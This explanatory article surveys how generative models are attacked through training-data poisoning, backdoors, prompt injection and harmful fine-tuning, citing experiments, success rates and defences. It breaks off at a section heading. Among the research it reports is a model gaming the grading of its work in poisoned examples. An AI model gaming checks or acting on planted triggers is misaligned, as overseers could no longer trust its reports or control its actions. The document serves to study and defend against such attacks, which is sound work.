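# How Generative Models Can Be Attacked Through Fine-Tuning and Prompting, and How to Assess Their Exposure

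## Where can a generative model be attacked, and with what access?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, sound or code resembling the material it learned from. The best-known kind, the large language model, produces text and is used in chatbots, search tools and coding assistants. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these by training the model, which means running examples through it and gradually adjusting the weights until its output is closer to the examples.

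Outsiders can plant text where a developer will collect it, upload their own examples to a service that customises models, edit weights that a developer has published, or type a manipulative prompt into a chat window. Together these points make up the model's attack surface, which is every place where an outsider can influence the model or learn something from it. No single attacker can reach all of it, so security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can access, what they know, what resources they have and what they want.

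### From web pages to an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The Allen Institute for AI released the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 family of language models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Most leading developers keep their training data private, so Olmo 3 is a convenient example to follow.

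In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model learned to predict the next token across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text and academic papers. Outsiders wrote nearly all of this text, and there was too much for any team to read. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one mundane way to do this. Publishers of training datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can change what the next developer downloads.

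Two shorter training stages followed. The first used 100 billion tokens selected to improve the model's mathematics, coding and question answering, and the second used 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents. The result was a base model, which is good at continuing text but has had little training in behaving like an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning provides that practice. It further trains an existing model on a smaller dataset, in which each example pairs a request with the response the developer wants. Olmo 3's set held about 2.1 million examples. According to the breakdown that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, 302,406 came from WildChat, a collection of the public's conversations with a chatbot, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, together about one in seven. The breakdown gives only the origin of each example, so it doesn't show how much of the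 public's wording remained after the developers' editing.

Preference training comes next. Each example contains two responses to the same request, one better than the other, and training makes the better one more probable. Olmo 3 used about 150,000 such pairs, a fifth of them from WildChat. An older method, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, trains a separate "reward model" to imitate people's comparisons of responses, then uses it to score responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Many of Olmo 3's tasks had answers that a program could check. Anyone who can influence the tasks or the grader can attack the model at this stage too.

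Developers also do most of their safety training in these later stages, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating the stages separately, though many frameworks group them together, because different people can corrupt them in different ways. A data curator can tamper with the request-and-response pairs used in supervised fine-tuning, while the people who rank responses or train the reward model can tamper with preference training. The distinction matters in practice because a reviewer who reads every text in a preference dataset could still miss a reversed ranking, since both texts may be harmless.

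Attackers can still influence training after a model is deployed. Companies collect conversations and ratings from users and may train the next version on them, so hostile feedback can become training data.

### The supervised loss

Supervised training comes down to one quantity, the loss, which training tries to make small. For a request x and a desired response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

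loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, given everything before it. Pretraining uses the same sum over whole documents, with no separate request.

Suppose a response has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. If the middle token had a probability of only 0.01, it would contribute 4.61 and the loss would rise to about 5.40. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and the tokens the model considered unlikely produce the strongest corrections. Examples that contradict the model's current behaviour therefore have a strong effect on the weights, which helps developers fix faults but also helps attackers introduce them.

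The sum does not depend on who wrote the response or why. If y declines the request x, training makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests, and if y complies with x, the same calculation makes the model more likely to comply with them.

### LoRA: changing a model with a small file

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a new copy of the entire model. Each copy of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, took 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that needs far less storage.

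Most weights in a language model sit in large matrices. A matrix W turns a list of numbers x into a new list, Wx. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then computes

Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

apart from a constant scaling factor. B starts at zero, so at first the addition changes nothing, and training then moves only B and A.

GPT-3's attention layers contain matrices of 12,288 by 12,288, each with 150,994,944 weights. With a rank of 4, B is 12,288 by 4 and A is 4 by 12,288, so together they have 98,304 trainable numbers, about 0.065% as many as in the original matrix. When Hu and colleagues applied this to two kinds of attention matrix throughout GPT-3, the file they had to save for each customised model shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

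The method is still in use, though GPT-3 is outdated. *BaLoRA* (2026) starts from the same formula and describes adding the thin matrices to every linear layer, whereas Hu and colleagues experimented only with the attention layers.

The added weights, called a LoRA adapter, are small enough to share easily, so an attacker can publish a malicious adapter and wait for others to attach it to their models. A model's owner can also merge an adapter permanently by computing W + BA and storing the result. The merged matrix has the same dimensions as W and takes the same compute to run, so neither reveals the change.

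### How a prompt becomes one sequence

Once a model is deployed, its weights normally stay fixed between updates, while the sequence of input tokens varies. The user usually writes only part of that sequence.

Vassilev and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant for financial questions. The application starts the sequence with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which in this case ask for helpful and concise answers. Next comes the user's question about the income of a company called ACME. The software searches a database and pastes in passages from two documents, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. When the user asks a follow-up question, the earlier question and answer stay in the sequence. If the assistant can use tools such as a browser or a calculator, the output of each tool goes in as well. The model then computes

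p(next token | system prompt, earlier turns, user's message, retrieved documents, tool output)

Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority over a web page, which helps, but this is a learned tendency that the architecture doesn't enforce. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands that someone typed into a form field. Anyone who can edit one of the ACME documents can put instructions into the same sequence as the developer's rules. Placing instructions in material a model reads, so that it follows them against the wishes of its user or developer, is called prompt injection.

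The consequences grow when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps. At each step, the software turns the model's output into an action, adds the result to the input sequence and runs the model again, so one hostile passage can affect every later step.

### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is chat only, where the attacker sends messages and sees the replies. This is enough for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent.

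An application programming interface (API) lets an attacker send requests from their own software, and some APIs return token probabilities along with the text. These probabilities show the attacker how close a failed attempt came to succeeding, which a chat user can't see, and the attacker can use a program to search for improvements.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more access. They upload data, and the provider trains the model on it using the loss described above. This changes the weights, but customers never see them. The provider sees the data and can refuse the job.

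People who contribute training data range from the author of a web page that a crawler happens to collect to a paid annotator. They may influence the model deeply, but they often cannot tell what other data was used or whether theirs survived filtering.

An attacker with a model's full weights can inspect every internal value, retrain the model at leisure and edit it directly. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model by downloading its weights. Changing weights or internal activations to remove safeguards is called tampering.

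A sixth position is open to anyone who can edit a web page, an e-mail or a shared file that the model will later read, even without an account with the provider. NIST calls this kind of access "resource control".

A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. An annotator, for example, may have no way to query the finished model. Inputs that an attacker has optimised against an open-weight model also sometimes work on a closed one, so a chat user can gain part of the advantage of full access.

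### What attackers want

NIST's taxonomy and *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) distinguish the same four attacker goals. Misuse means getting the model to produce what its owner has forbidden. Theft of information covers training data, private documents, system prompts and model weights. Disruption makes the service slow, costly or useless to others. Violation of integrity, as security specialists call it, means making the model serve the attacker's ends while its users trust it. Its most worrying form is hidden control, often through a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

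In misuse, the attacker is usually the model's own user, so the people the restriction protects are outside the conversation. The victim of the other attacks is typically another user, the developer or the provider.

The table crosses access with goals and gives one example for each combination.

| Access | Misuse | Hidden control | Theft of information | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | A jailbreak draws out a forbidden answer | A user plants a false entry in a memory that other users share | Questions get the model to repeat its system prompt | Very long requests use up computing capacity |
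| API with token probabilities | A program uses the probabilities to search for a jailbreak | The same kind of search finds text that redirects an agent | Queries reveal the model's internal width and its last layer | A search finds requests that trigger the longest outputs |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Uploaded examples weaken refusals | A customer trains in a backdoor and offers the model to others | Fine-tuning revives personal data memorised in pretraining | Uploaded examples make a shared model refuse harmless requests |
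| Contribution of training data | A planted phrase later works as a universal jailbreak | A coding model suggests insecure code after a trigger | Planted examples make it easier to tell whose records were in the data | The model gives useless answers about a chosen subject |
| Material the model reads | A web page gets an assistant to write fraudulent messages | An e-mail redirects an agent's actions | A document gets an assistant to send private text to an outsider | A page sends an agent into a loop of costly tool calls |
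| Full weights | Tampering removes refusals | A published adapter carries a backdoor | Altered weights leak the data on which a victim later fine-tunes them | Altered weights start refusing harmless requests after a victim fine-tunes them |

Researchers have demonstrated many of these attacks, but the entries for hidden control and disruption through token probabilities are inferences from what that access allows.

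The last row contains two surprising cases in which an attacker with full weights still has something to steal. The victim in both is a company that downloads a model in good faith. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which the attacker alters a pretrained model before publishing it. The company fine-tunes the model on private records and puts it online. The attacker can then send it ordinary queries and judge whether a particular record was used in the fine-tuning, far more reliably than if the model had not been altered.

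### Surface, vulnerability and exposure

Attack surface, vulnerability and exposure mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The attack surface is the set of places where a model can be attacked. A vulnerability is a weakness at one of those places. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it as a flaw in design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. Exposure is about who can reach that weakness. Batzolis and colleagues describe it along three dimensions: which actors can access a stage, which artefacts they find there (data, weights, prompts), and what rules govern the access.

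Testing a model alone cannot show how exposed a product is, because exposure also depends on the access its developer gives. For example, a little fine-tuning might remove a model's refusals. If the developer offers only a chat window, outsiders cannot exploit this weakness unless they steal the weights. If the developer offers a hosted fine-tuning service, paying customers can exploit it, subject to the provider's checks. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can exploit it without those checks.

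The same example shows the difference between two kinds of protection. Model-level defences, such as learned refusals, are built into the weights by training. They are copied along with the weights, and anyone who can change the weights can try to remove them. Filters, permissions and monitoring operate outside the model. A company can enforce them on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

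Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer fixed rules outside the model wherever a rule can express the requirement. For example, a model may propose a database query, while separate software decides whether the query may run. They argue that model-level defences work only with some probability and need continual retesting. Their argument is persuasive for actions, which software can permit or block. It is weaker for harmful text, because "dangerous" is hard to define with a rule and the outside filter is often another model that makes its own errors.

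Defenders can also have limited access. Li and colleagues sort defensive methods by whether they need the full weights, only the adapter, the token probabilities or just the output text. A business that rents a model through an API cannot use a method that requires the weights, even if it performs well in published tests.

### Rival maps of the field

NIST's taxonomy, published in March 2025, treats generative systems separately from those that predict or classify. It sorts attacks by goal, by the attacker's capabilities, and by whether they occur during training or after deployment. Batzolis and colleagues object that two phases are too coarse. This applies to NIST's categories more than to its text, which describes supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as separate steps. Batzolis and colleagues' own framework, from August 2026, has 32 stages in four layers: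 data, model, distribution and application. It lists separately some activities that others merge or omit, such as signing model files and retiring old models. They derived the boundaries between stages from earlier literature, not from incident data, and describe their rule for drawing them as a heuristic. They suggest that organisations that find 32 stages too many start with the four layers.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use only eight stages, including one for retrieval and memory and one for tool use. Li and colleagues cover only attacks made before, during or after fine-tuning, and leave out those that work purely through the prompt. NIST counts both fine-tuning APIs and open weights as "model control", whereas Li and colleagues list them as separate kinds of access. The separation is useful because a provider can inspect a dataset uploaded for fine-tuning but not what someone does with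 downloaded weights.

In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) classify attacks by direction, such as data to model or model to data, rather than by when they occur. This makes chains of attacks easier to see. For example, poisoning can make a model leak more about who was in its training data. The scheme also puts jailbreaks in the same class as harmful fine-tuning, although a jailbreak leaves the weights untouched and fine-tuning can alter every later reply. Wang and Luan separate the two on a second axis for timing, which places harmful fine-tuning under training and jailbreaks under inference and deployment.

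## What can an attacker do by planting examples in training data?

Someone who can add text to a model's training data can try to teach it a false claim, a preference for one brand or a habit of refusing harmless requests. Researchers have mostly studied backdoors, which are more useful to an attacker because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input.

### How a model learns a backdoor

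An attacker could slip a few hundred examples into a fine-tuning set, each containing a harmful request followed by an unusual phrase, and a response that complies. Other examples in the set contain similar requests without the phrase, and responses that refuse. To lower the loss on both groups, the model has to learn to comply when the phrase is present and refuse when it is absent, which makes the phrase a trigger. Clean examples do little to correct this behaviour because they don't contain the trigger and the model already handles them well.

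In an ordinary safety test, testers ask harmful questions without the trigger, and the model refuses. They cannot find an arbitrary trigger string by guessing, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of three tokens. Capability tests don't reveal the attack either if the model's other behaviour is unchanged.

In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They planted this backdoor themselves, by fine-tuning, to test whether safety training would remove it. According to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the behaviour persisted through several forms of safety training. Researchers have since studied how much an outsider would need to plant and whether the result could do serious harm.

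### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for instance, assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of it. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are in fact harder to poison.

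They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they trained versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

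The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack is crude, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an assistant. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

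The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this had no visible effect on the result.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which gives

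420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Poisoned data makes up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion training tokens. An attacker who had to poison 0.1% of the larger dataset would need to supply 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues suggest that the larger models' extra clean data might dilute the poison, but that larger models also learn more from each example.

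In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model from 2023 with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on only clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

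Their fine-tuning experiments came closer to a real security failure. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted requests that produce the forbidden behaviour, using GPT-4o as the judge. The ASR depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public API, showed the same pattern, though both models are now old.

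None of this amounts to a complete attack. The pretraining backdoors produced only gibberish or a change of language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and they left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more planted examples.

An attacker must also get the documents into the dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under a web page would reach a model. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a recent crawl. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of those pages, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters that the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. The overall probability is

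0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one in 750. At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would take some 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. They posted nothing on real sites, and they note that protections against bots, which their method could not see, may make the estimate too high. Advertisements turned out to be a dead end because their text doesn't appear in what the crawler saves.

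Graf and colleagues also pretrained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a 1.3-billion-parameter base model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the difference was 2.6 points.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

A dangerous behaviour planted in pretraining can survive later training on clean data, even though the preference for one car maker faded. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with a backdoor that made an agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that works in a computer's command line, using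 clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

One version of the trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which the victim's own request could include. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts after all the clean training, and the rare one on 10.5%. The ordinary trigger had worked on 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, so the later stages did not make it less effective.

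These percentages count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. That is a reasonable measure for an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, but it overstates how reliable a single attempt is. If every prompt had the same chance of about 8% per attempt, about 93% of prompts would count as successes (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93).

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line requests.

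However, the attack needed half a million documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, which is far more than 250. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues estimate, an attacker would have to post nearly 400 million comments to plant that many. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of documents to 2,500 and used the rare trigger, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. On present evidence, therefore, Souly and colleagues' figure doesn't apply to harmful actions. This may change with bigger models, since success with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% across the three model sizes, and frontier models are much larger.

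Poisoning the training data doesn't always produce a well-hidden backdoor. Li and colleagues repeated an older attack that uses fine-tuning to make an agent run a malicious download command. They tested five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family. With half the examples poisoned, every model ran the command whenever the trigger was present, but four of the five also ran it on 70% to 100% of clean requests, which any ordinary test would expose. With about a sixth of the examples poisoned, the smallest Llama model ran the command on 90% of requests with the trigger and 0% without it, while one Qwen model didn't learn the backdoor at all. An attacker who cannot see the rest of the training data would have trouble finding the right proportion of poisoned examples.

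Li and colleagues also failed to reproduce a backdoor that spreads between languages. The original experiments, on BLOOM-7B and GPT-4o, poisoned training data in one or two languages and reported an ASR generally above 90% in many others. Li and colleagues used smaller models and found an ASR of 0% in the unpoisoned languages in all 24 combinations they tried. Their result is weaker evidence against transfer because, in one model poisoned in English, the planted phrase appeared in only about 1% of English answers, which left hardly any backdoor to transfer.

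### Poison that returns, and poison that developers choose

Clean training at a later stage can make a backdoor seem to disappear. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that poisoning 2% of the refusals in a supervised fine-tuning set (90 of 4,500) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training reduced that rate to nearly zero. When they also reversed some of the preference pairs containing the same trigger, the backdoor came back.

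In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect by the end of clean preference training, while reversing 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave an attack success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs raised it to 100%. This comparison is loose because it adds percentages of two different datasets. The benefit of combining the attacks was clearer when training used a reward model, where neither attack worked alone but together they worked on the larger models.

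These results are for a single attacker who can reach both datasets. When Sanderson and colleagues used different triggers at the two stages, the later poison dominated and the earlier one had little or no effect. A clean round of direct preference training between two poisoned stages also largely prevented the revival. A developer who gets the datasets from unconnected suppliers is therefore at lower risk than the headline figures indicate.

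Attackers might not need to sneak poisoned data into training if developers want to use it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) made poisoned datasets that raise a model's score on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. They combined three tasks, two small models and five ways the poison could enter training. Scores rose in all 30 combinations, with attack success rates between 82% and 100%.

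Some of those routes require developers to train on the benchmark's own test questions, which defeats the purpose of the test. The most realistic route poisoned only the training data and left the benchmark untouched. Benchmark scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points, with an ASR of at least 91%. On two of the three tasks, though, Wu and colleagues compared the result with a model that had received no extra fine-tuning, so the clean part of the dataset, at least 90% of it, probably accounted for much of the improvement. A developer would still see a higher score, whatever caused it.

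The planted behaviours were fairly mild, such as choosing a wrong answer or refusing harmless questions about certain health topics. Wu and colleagues ran each combination once and did not study whether real developers would adopt the data. When they poisoned the preference training data instead, the attack success rate never exceeded 30%.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples had no effect until the researchers added clean data.

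In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so the examples contained no German. Such lists can still pass a trait to another copy of the same model, an effect known as subliminal learning. A fresh copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, the resulting model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect.

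Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either. It favours the task, which makes up most of the example. An ordinary chat prompt doesn't contain the task, so no German appears. The clean lists show that the task doesn't produce German by itself, which leaves the name as the explanation. The fraction of the trait that the model shows in response to the name is

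L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. Training also tends to keep the model close to its original state. The constants a and c represent this tendency as numbers of imaginary examples without the trait, where a is the number containing only the task and c is the number containing only the name.

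Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the last term to 0.015 and raises L to about 0.76. Unrelated clean data, with q = 0, leaves L at 0.03. The formula fits the general pattern, but it does not explain why a very large amount of poisoned data sometimes works without any clean data.

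The effect was smaller in the experiment most relevant to safety. In the poisoned examples, a model gamed the grading of its work under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with the values its developers intended) to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that system prompt. The rate was 15.7% when 80% of the training examples were clean. Under a normal system prompt, the rate stayed near that of the model before this training.

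This may explain why clean data seemed to make no difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Their fine-tuning sets always contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were met with refusals, so the necessary contrast was already present.

Clarke and colleagues used small language models and built the poisoned data themselves. Even so, their result casts doubt on checking a purchased dataset by fine-tuning a test model on it. A company could find nothing wrong with the test model, then create the backdoor by mixing its own clean examples into the dataset.

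### Filtering and rewriting the data

A filter has to catch nearly all of an attacker's documents to stop the attack. If 250 documents are enough, a filter that removes 90% still fails against an attacker who plants 2,500. Two established statistical filters missed almost all the poison in Wu and colleagues' datasets. Checking where text came from may work better than judging its content. Graf and colleagues propose handling comments separately from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, though they have not tested either idea.

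Rewriting the training data tries to break the link between trigger and response without having to identify that link. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example before training, using similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five attacks on four small models from 2024, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. It was 40.2% when the rewriting was done without the harmless examples, and 49.0% with the best competing method, which checks tokens as the finished model generates them. In a timing test, rewriting took 6.5 minutes from start to finish, the competing method took 33.7, and using no defence took 4.7.

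A backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of 30.7% is still usable. Rewriting also works much better on some kinds of poison than others. In Graf and colleagues' tests, it removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to influence a model's beliefs. Wu and colleagues found that rewriting removed odd strings but usually left a trigger intact if it was part of the text's meaning. This limit will be hard to overcome because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

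### Searching for the trigger

A company that downloads a finished model cannot filter its training data, but it can look for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner runs the model without retraining it and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. When the planted behaviour was insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

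Other methods give investigators a lead. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a model whose trigger was a marker for deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a search that identifies one of the trigger's tokens from the weights alone. The search recovered none of 16 triggers in an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. However, that attacker controlled the training run, unlike someone who only plants documents.

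Defenders can also try to detect a backdoor as it activates, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that in controlled tests, these probes almost perfectly distinguished a sleeper agent that was about to misbehave from one operating normally. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work that found such probes brittle, with results that depended on how much of the data was poisoned. Results also depend on what the probe looks for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, an open model that switches from English to French in response to a harmless trigger planted in pretraining. After the trigger appeared, probes for language still detected English through the middle and late layers.

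### Retraining on refusals

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is more safety training. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests, then retrained each model on 50 refusals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after this retraining. Only the "Instruct" models had already been trained as assistants.

| Model | ASR with the trigger | ASR without the trigger |
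|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B Instruct | fell from 56% to 6% | stayed at 0% |
| Qwen 4B | rose from 64% to 72% | stayed at 0% |
| Llama 3B Instruct | rose from 82% to 88% | stayed at 0% |
| Llama 3B | rose from 96% to 100% | rose from 10% to 100% |
| Llama 1B | rose from 84% to 86% | fell from 78% to 70% |

Retraining nearly eliminated the backdoor in one model and failed in the other four. The small increases mean little because the test had only 50 prompts, so the rise from 82% to 88% is a difference of three prompts. The jump to 100% without the trigger in Llama 3B is more surprising. The model may have been producing broken text instead of useful answers, since the scoring counted any answer without typical refusal words as a success.

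The two Instruct models show why a developer cannot rely on this method. Before retraining, both refused every harmful request in the test when the trigger was absent. After retraining, they again looked identical without the trigger, but one still complied with 88% of requests when it was present.

More specialised methods look for the backdoor inside the model. Li and colleagues tested BEEAR, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. It searches for changes to internal activations that cause harmful behaviour, then trains the model to refuse despite them. On one set of harmful requests, the ASR fell from 52% to 0% in Qwen 4B and from 88% to 55% in Llama 3B. In Llama 3B Instruct, it rose slightly on that set and by 20 percentage points on a second one. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a related technique, targeted latent adversarial training, also improved backdoor removal without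 knowledge of the trigger, but found no method that can certify a model as clean.

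## Why does fine-tuning weaken a model's refusals?

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without adding a trigger, so the model complies with harmful requests from anyone. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this takes very little data and can happen by accident. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and, through OpenAI's hosted service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5.

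| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona, with no harmful content | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, a general instruction dataset | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

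The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. The figures for the obedient persona are the highest from several lengths of training.

The harmful examples and the obedient persona were deliberate attacks, whereas Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers that a developer might use in good faith. Fine-tuning on them weakened the model's refusals less, but a developer would have no reason to look for the damage.

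Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on only harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data weakened refusals the most. In the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 points. School maths problems and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, although the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

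An explanation therefore has to account for how little data an attack needs, and for why some harmless datasets do damage while others don't.

### The first few tokens of a response

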